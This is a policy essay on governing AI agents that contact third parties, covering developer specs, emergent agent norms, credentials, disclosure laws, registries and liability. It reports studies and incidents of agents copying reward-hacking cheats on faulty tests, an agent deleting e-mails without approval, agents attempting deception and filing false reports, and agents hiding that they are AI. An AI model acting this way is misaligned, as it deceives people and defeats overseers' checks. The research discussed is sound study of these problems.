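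Whether norms can form in time depends on the kind of harm. Some mistakes are easy to reverse because a company can change its agent's defaults for every user at once, far faster than Bell could teach its subscribers to give their names. That favours waiting for norms to form. But nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it, and Sataua quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto making the same point about the financial records an agent reads when a user connects a credit card.

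Agents are also spreading quickly. Of the 30 in the Index, 24 were released or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Downloads of Muse rose sharply after its launch, and OpenAI has since released "dots", assistants that keep working when the user is not looking. People had decades to settle on telephone manners while the number of subscribers grew. Agents that conceal what they are may become normal in a fraction of that time, and users who rely on them will then have a reason to resist change.

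### What developers ask of their models

The companies that train the models have written rules about how the models should treat people. These rules matter because nearly all of the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they mostly concern users and cover third parties only marginally.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims. OpenAI revised it in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions do not cover, and organises the guidance around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. The value most relevant to third parties is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*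 (2026), this includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The revision also added following social norms as a default.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions line by line. The Spec ranks its rules by who may change them. Neither users nor developers could previously override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. It is now a user-level rule, which a user may explicitly set aside, even though it often protects other people. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already permit. But the new version puts more emphasis on not exposing private information, which is among the rules that nobody can override. A model that followed it would hesitate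 to give out a home address, though the address in the Muse case belonged to the user, who could have agreed to share it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses third parties more directly. It asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people in a conversation even when they are not its principals, meaning the people it acts for. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. It should not deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

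Like the rule that Stanford HAI proposed, the last of these requires disclosure only when someone asks. It could have helped the radio host in Brisbane only once she became suspicious, and it would not have helped the buyer in Toronto, who had no reason to ask.

OpenAI's default of following social norms has a different weakness, in that there may be no norms for conduct that only agents make possible. A model that books a table by telephone can follow manners established over a century of telephone use, but there are no settled expectations yet about whether an agent may write to a stranger unprompted, how often it may try again, or whether it may answer in its user's name. If regulators leave these matters to norms and developers tell their models to follow norms, the models' own behaviour will strongly influence what people get used to, and so what the norm becomes.

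These documents also describe what the companies intend, but a model may behave differently, and a business that builds an agent adds its own instructions.

### Whether agents form norms among themselves

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, so they could develop shared rules without anyone writing them. The clearest evidence that groups of language models can settle on a common practice comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), which used a laboratory exercise called the naming game.

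1. A program picks two agents at random from a group of 24, all copies of the same model.
2. Each chooses a letter from the same list of ten, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose the same amount.
4. Each agent's next prompt includes a record of its last five games, and the program picks another pair.

The prompts did not mention a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. Matches were rare at first, but with three of the four models tested, every agent was choosing the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

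The groups favoured some letters over others, although all were equally good. This happened even when the model showed no preference on its first turn, because the bias developed during the games. In a version with two letters, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had failed. But by the third game, an agent with a mixed record treated the two letters differently. These small differences built up as the agents met one another, and testing each agent alone would have missed them.

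The researchers also planted agents that always chose the rival letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. Overturning a group's favoured letter took more of them than overturning the other letter.

Barrie and Törnberg replied that the models had probably read about such games in training and were repeating the known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that knowing the game would not tell an agent which letter to choose. When they asked the models about the prompt, every one assumed that it faced a single opponent, and an agent that stuck to the first letter that worked with that opponent would have prevented the group from agreeing. This is a good answer to the critics' explanation of how the groups converged. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu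 and colleagues (2026) object instead that near-identical agents with no interests of their own are a poor model of a society.

The experiment is of limited use to a regulator because the groups only had to agree on a letter and never had to restrain anyone. A disclosure norm would have to restrain agents, since an agent may make a sale by not saying that it is an AI.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments there. About 18 per cent of the posts contained instructions, and replies to these were more likely than replies to other posts to warn against unsafe or risky behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most of the site's communities had recognisable posting habits. When machine-readable messages from a shared protocol spread into communities devoted to other topics,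 30 of the affected communities discussed them, and 21 of those had at least one complaint.

This looks like disapproval, which a norm needs, but the measurements are crude. Manik and Wang counted a post as containing instructions if it used words such as "do", "use" or "should", and recognised a warning by words such as "unsafe". One complaint in a whole community is also a low threshold, and neither result shows that an offender changed its conduct. The security firm Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person posing as one. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Riegler and Gautam found a less orderly site, with coordinated networks of bots and attempts at manipulation in 19,802 posts.

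*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the best test of whether agents restrain one another, because it gave them a reason to break a rule. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. Agents could submit the correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected.

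| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments and are not strictly comparable, but the gap between the second and third rows is too large for that to matter. The agents could see the rule throughout, and most ignored it once they had seen the cheat succeed. Bicchieri's account predicts similar behavior from people who no longer believe that others comply.

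Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. The second is that the record showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. Both probably played a part, since changing only the label made a large difference but did not stop the copying.

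Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat marked as accepted. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. The experiments also covered only one kind of work, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Cheating could spread among agents even when solutions were not labelled as passed or failed. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

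In one experiment, disapproval from other agents reduced cheating. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and only two cheated after two warnings. Warnings were much weaker once the cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning. The warnings worked partly because the agents could read them. A buyer left standing outside a building can give the seller a bad rating, but he cannot post a warning where the next agent will see it.

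## Ways to govern AI agents, set against the earlier cases

Governments and companies have six main ways to deal with agents that contact third parties. Each has a precedent in the earlier cases, and most can work together.

| Option | Who acts | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Users and the people their agents contact | Telephone manners |
| Defaults | The developer | Caller ID blocking |
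| Gatekeeper rules | Websites, platforms and mail providers | Call signing and Google's rules for bulk e-mail |
| Duty to disclose | Legislators | California's 2018 bot law |
| Registry of refusals | A public agency | The Do Not Call Registry |
| Liability | Courts and legislators | Sellers' responsibility for the telemarketers they hire |

### Waiting

If a regulator waits, existing law stays in place while people work out what they expect of agents. People are most likely to work this out for personal agents, because those who use them will also hear from other people's agents.

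The best argument for waiting is that an early rule can lock in the wrong default. In 1992 the FCC made households refuse telemarketers one company at a time, and that default lasted eleven years. Colorado made a more recent false start in 2024, when it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King 2026), the state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one. The reversal also suggests that a state can correct an early law fairly easily if it leaves enough time before the law applies.

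Disclosure rules could also burden helpful uses. Suppose a woman who cannot speak clearly has an agent call dentists to find an appointment. If half the receptionists hang up on hearing that the caller is a machine, she needs twice as many calls to get the same result. Receptionists might get used to such calls in a few years, and a regulator who waited would learn whether they had.

But a bad practice can become established in the meantime. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of smartphones, whose early software left users' data largely open to anyone who wrote an app. Apple and Google restricted access only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the FTC. By then, data brokers had built a business on the data.

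Agents are already overstepping their instructions. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent had deleted her e-mails although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. Such tests do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part.

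### Defaults that developers set

A developer can build restraint into an agent before anyone uses it. For example, the agent could say in its first message that it is an AI, ask its user before accepting an offer or giving out an address, and write to a stranger only once unless the stranger replies.

The dispute over caller ID showed how much defaults matter to people who never change their settings. An AI agent's defaults matter even more to third parties, because only the agent's user can change them. The buyer whom Muse sent to an empty meeting in Toronto could not have turned on a confirmation step, even if he had known he was dealing with an agent.

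But developers earn their money from users, or from steering them. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe Amazon's shopping agent, which draws on a customer's whole shopping history while Amazon gains from keeping the customer in its app. They propose a duty of loyalty, which would require developers and deployers to act in the user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. This would help users but might harm third parties. If buyers pay more when they think they are dealing with a person, an agent loyal only to the seller has a reason not to disclose that it is a machine.

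Developers can answer that a few companies supply the models behind most agents, so good defaults in those models would spread widely. This is true of the agents that big companies sell, but less so of open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which spread quickly in 2026 even though, according to the brief, its makers built it without safety guardrails.

Optional protections also tend to be adopted unevenly. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, originally had no built-in way to check whether an agent had permission to use a service. Later versions added an optional check, which some developers leave out.

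### Verified identities

Gatekeepers can refuse agents that do not prove who is responsible for them. Engineers could build a system for this largely from existing standards, including OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

1. A user signs in to a service that knows them and gives the agent a limited permission, such as booking one hotel room for up to $150 this week.
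2. The service issues a credential, a small signed file that records the agent's provider, the permission and an expiry date.
3. The agent shows the credential to the hotel's website.
4. The website checks the signature and allows only what the permission covers.
5. If the agent misbehaves, the website refuses it and complains to the provider. The user can cancel the permission at any time.

This resembles how telephone companies sign calls, but a signed call shows at best that the caller may use a number, while the credential also shows what the agent's user allowed it to do. The hotel could then refuse a $400 booking instead of arguing about it afterwards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets, which hold official electronic proofs of identity, could store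 such credentials for agents.

A credential would make it easier to trace the result of an agent's task to someone, which the maintainer whom MJ Rathbun attacked could not do. It would not prevent a dishonest user from giving an agent a dishonest task.

### When a site may turn an agent away

A gatekeeper that can identify agents can also exclude them for its own benefit. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms already do this, using laws and contracts written for older bots. Those bots mostly copied prices, harvested data or sent nuisance messages, whereas an agent may be doing something its user could lawfully do by hand.

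One such law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, which forbids access to a computer without authorisation. After threatening Perplexity, Amazon sued the company. Pattison and colleagues read the preliminary injunction in that case as a move towards a rule that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Under such a rule, an agent that entered a customer's account with only the customer's permission would be breaking the law. In March 2026 a court temporarily allowed Perplexity's shopping agents to continue. Platforms also ban automated access in their terms of service and can sue those who ignore the ban.

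Pattison and colleagues propose three principles.

- **Delegation.** If a person is entitled to use a service, they should normally be able to send an authenticated agent to use it for them.
- **Transparency.** Agents should identify themselves and show that someone has authorised them. In return, platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform may restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm, if the restriction suits that purpose, no milder one would work, and its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

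On this view an agent is like a browser, and a shop should not care which browser a customer uses. Pattison and colleagues accept that a service may stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, because a friend might otherwise have paid. An agent would never have been a customer, so the service loses no sale when a customer lets one use their account. If the agent also collected training data for its developer, it would exceed what its user had delegated, and the service could block it.

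Under proportional restriction, a site may act against fraud, heavy traffic or threats to other people's privacy, and may limit a support group to humans. This approach would allow Wikipedia's block on TomWikiAssist. A platform may not exclude agents merely to protect its market position or to push customers towards its own agent.

The principles are least convincing on advertising. Pattison and colleagues suggest that lost advertising revenue may not justify blocking an agent, because the law lets people use ad blockers. But a site may also refuse to show pages to people who use ad blockers, so the comparison supports the user's freedom to choose a tool but doesn't oblige the site to serve it. Their better answer to the lost revenue is payment. People rarely want to decide whether one article is worth three cents, but an agent could make thousands of such decisions for them.

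Traffic is a more practical objection. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. On Cloudflare's network in 2025, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users, so a site that admitted agents might also let in many scrapers posing as agents. But a site could turn away any visitor without a valid credential and limit any agent that overloaded it.

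The principles mainly concern a user's access to a platform, and fit less well when an agent contacts a person. Many permissions are harmless only because people have limited time. Anyone may message the seller of a second-hand bicycle, but few buyers would message all 200 sellers in a city. If 1,000 buyers each had an agent that did so, every seller would receive 1,000 messages, though each buyer would have done only what the site allows. Under proportional restriction, the site could set a limit, but only after showing that the harm was real or credibly foreseeable.

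How much an agent should disclose also depends on whether it is dealing with a website or a person. Pattison and colleagues would let an agent that reads a public page prove that somebody has authorised it without naming them, since its user could have read the page anonymously. That seems right for a page such as a council's rubbish timetable, but someone who receives an unexpected offer from an agent has more reason to want to know who authorised it.

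### Reputation scores for agents

Platforms where agents interact could also let agents report misconduct. Agents on Moltbook sometimes objected to each other's behaviour, but there was little sign that their objections had any consequences. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether a system designed to enforce norms could do better.

In three simulated settings, AI agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished a shared lake. Half of the agents in each group were bad actors. Some had instructions to win at any cost or to misuse the reporting system. Others ran on models trained on bad advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the simulations. Every agent knew the rules and could report others for breaking them.

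In the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent. The models trained on bad advice and code broke the rules more often and filed false reports against honest competitors without being told to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, honest agents were removed almost as fast as these models. Usenet's cancel messages were open to similar abuse.

The same models reported mostly real offenders in the fishing simulation. Agents there benefited by stopping others from emptying the lake, whereas in the other settings they benefited by removing any rival, honest or not.

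Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted. If *v* of an agent's reports have proved valid and *f* false, the basic score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent can keep a decent score under this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. The improved version replaces *f* with *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report carries a larger penalty than the one before. The table compares the two formulas, with *k* set at 3.

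| Reporter | Basic score | Score with rising penalties |
|---|---|---|
| New agent with no reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 valid reports, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 50 valid, 50 false | 0.50 | 0.01 |

One report from a new agent is enough to make the system check the accused. An agent with a score of 0.07 would need to file about ten. The system with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. A harsher system, which expelled any agent that filed a false report, did best in several combinations but worse than chance in another, because it also expelled honest agents that made mistakes.

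These were simulations of 15 rounds, in which a language model decided who had really broken the rules. Expelled agents stayed out, but on a real platform an operator could open a new account and start again with a score of 0.67, as spammers did when providers closed their accounts. Reputation scores therefore need something like verified identities to work.

### A duty to disclose

Stanford HAI's 2021 proposal, the shibboleth rule, would require an AI to identify itself when asked. The AI would produce a cryptographic token containing a product identifier and, if the system learns as it goes, a fingerprint of its ownership and training history. The token could therefore help to trace responsibility as well as show that the system is an AI.

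A valid token shows that the other party is using an AI, or wants to seem to be, but a missing token does not show that they are human. Another concern discussed in the proposal is that people might pose as bots to escape blame. A person on the telephone would need software to check the cryptographic token. The rule also raises the question of whether a human employee who supervises a chatbot counts as a machine if the chatbot writes most of the words.

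Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply AI systems must design them so that people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, even if they don't ask. The European Commission applies this to agents that make bookings, handle letters, negotiate or buy things. If a supplier cannot predict when its agent will meet a person, it should build the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

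The guidelines settle several details that a voluntary norm would probably leave vague.

- A spoken statement at the start of a call is enough in most cases, but a tone is not.
- A notice in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the software an "assistant".
- The agent must also disclose when someone asks what it is, or seems confused about it.
- A supplier may skip the notice if it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but only where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt.
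- An employee may send a message that an AI drafted without disclosing the AI, if the employee has properly reviewed it. The mere possibility of human review does not count.

The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they are acting for. This would address much of Kgomo's complaint about the e-mail from "Christopher", and would have told the buyer in Toronto that he was dealing with Muse, not Robb. But Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The article's duty protects only people, so an agent that only loads a website's pages does not have to identify itself to the site.

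When one company's model runs on another's platform for a third company, it can be unclear who should disclose. Putting the duty on the supplier resolves some of this uncertainty. The company that offers the finished agent under its own name is responsible, even if the user is a private person whom the act does not otherwise cover.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Older systems received extra time to start marking images and text, but not to meet this duty. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose supplier also built the underlying model, which should include the main agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. National authorities supervise most others. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

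Enforcement may vary a good deal between countries. EU member states were supposed to name their AI Act authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that effective enforcement depends on states naming these authorities and giving them enough resources.

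American states have mostly legislated on companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. The laws typically require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and to respond safely if a user mentions self-harm, with further protection for children. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California's followed on 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*).

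These laws put the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, and they mainly concern that company's own users, not people who receive calls from a stranger's agent. Washington's law also excludes systems used only for customer service (The National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover any AI service open to the public whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation. Maine, New Jersey and Utah also have disclosure laws that are not limited to companion chatbots.

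California's 2018 bot law relied on public officials for enforcement, but its new law on companion chatbots lets individuals sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Orrick sees a trend toward laws that allow this. As with Gmail's complaint button, the change could matter because people who notice a breach no longer have to persuade an official to act on it.

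The most serious objection to a duty to disclose is that it penalises honest and useful agents while swindlers ignore it. Disclosure has lowered sales and cooperation in experiments, and it would mean extra calls for the woman looking for a dentist. Stanford HAI raises a harder case, an AI crisis counsellor that might help only if callers believe it is human. The European duty has no exception for such a counsellor. People may also stop reading notices if they see too many, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

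Part of the reply is that a general rule treats competitors alike, so an honest firm does not lose customers to rivals that don't disclose their agents. People are also entitled to hang up on a machine, even if doing so is sometimes unwise. That reasoning is weaker when someone uses an agent because of a disability, but a regulator could keep the duty to disclose and forbid businesses to refuse calls made on behalf of disabled customers.

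A disclosure law will not make swindlers honest, but it may help gatekeepers and prosecutors act against them, because it is easier to prove that a machine failed to identify itself than that its operator meant to defraud someone.

### Lists of people who refuse contact

An agency could keep a registry of people who do not want AI agents to contact them and require agents to check it before writing or calling. The Do Not Call Registry did this for telemarketing and greatly reduced calls from firms that obeyed the law.

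Refusing senders one at a time would fail faster with agents than it did with telemarketers. If a million small businesses each had an agent that wrote to the same person once every ten years, that person would get about 270 messages a day. Even if every business honoured every refusal, that number would not fall much.

A registry of e-mail addresses could become a target for spammers, as the FTC feared in 2004. To reduce that risk, agents could check one address at a time and receive only a yes or no, instead of downloading the whole list. A spammer could still check guessed addresses, so the registry would have to accept queries only from agents with verified identities and limit how many each could make.

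People would also need more detailed choices than they have for sales calls. A plumber might welcome an agent booking a repair but not one selling advertising, and a single list cannot distinguish them. Agents could easily handle such preferences, as crawlers do with robots.txt. But as with robots.txt, people who had never heard of the list would count as willing to be contacted unless the law required consent for a first sales message.

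Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released in June 2026, proposes a different kind of registry. Companies that provide agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The registry would help to identify agents that ignored a refusal of contact, though it would not give people a way to refuse. Like the duty of loyalty, the draft mainly protects the users of agents, by forbidding an agent to benefit itself at its user's expense.

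### Liability for what an agent does

Using liability to govern AI agents requires deciding who pays for the harm they cause. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American summary of agency law, argues that the word "agent" has confused matters, as Mik (2026) explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of her article. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else under that person's control, owes that person duties, and may have to pay for losses personally. Software cannot agree to anything and owns nothing, so DeMott regards it as an instrument that a developer makes and a user deploys, even when it works unsupervised.

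If software is a tool, whoever uses it is responsible for what it does and cannot blame it as they might blame a disobedient employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice its chatbot gave a passenger about fares. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

DeMott would still borrow one idea from agency law, apparent authority. If a company leads outsiders to reasonably believe that someone may act for it, the company is bound by what that person does, even if it had privately forbidden the act. Applied to software, this would protect a customer who accepted an offer that an AI was not supposed to make. Mik doubts that the idea is needed, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. She also points out that it assumes the outsider sees two parties. Customers of an online shop probably don't distinguish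 the shop from its bot, and the buyer in Toronto did not know there was a bot.

DeMott warns that treating software as a legal agent would have side effects. The law assumes that a company knows whatever its agents learn in the course of their duties, so it might treat a business as knowing everything its AI had processed. Mik thinks courts should be wary of applying this rule to information buried inside a model. The rule is more attractive for what people tell an agent directly. If someone tells an AI caller not to ring again, it seems fair to treat the company as knowing.

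Making the user liable leaves a gap when the agent does something the user never asked for. Robb says he did not tell Muse to invite anyone to his home. A buyer with a serious loss could pursue Robb, who would then have to recover the money from Meta. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would close this gap by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

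Developers could reasonably object that they cannot foresee every use of a general tool, and that users would blame the software for actions they had told it to take. Liability might also drive out small developers, as a bond might drive out small telephone companies. The objection about users' instructions is the easiest to answer, because developers can keep records of them, as Meta's investigations of complaints about Muse suggest. A court could presume that the user did not intend an action unless the developer showed the instruction for it, much as Norway makes advertisers prove that they have not retouched a picture.

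Small losses are a harder problem, since few people will sue over a wasted evening. Suppose again that skipping a confirmation step is worth 5 cents a sale to the developer, and that one sale in 100 goes wrong. If only one victim in 20 makes a claim, the developer pays on one sale in 2,000. Adding the step would then save the developer money only if each claim cost it more than $100, but a wasted trip might cost the buyer only $10. A law could set a fixed payment of more than $100 for each breach. Or a regulator could count small complaints about each agent, as Google does with spam reports, and act against the developer once they passed a limit.
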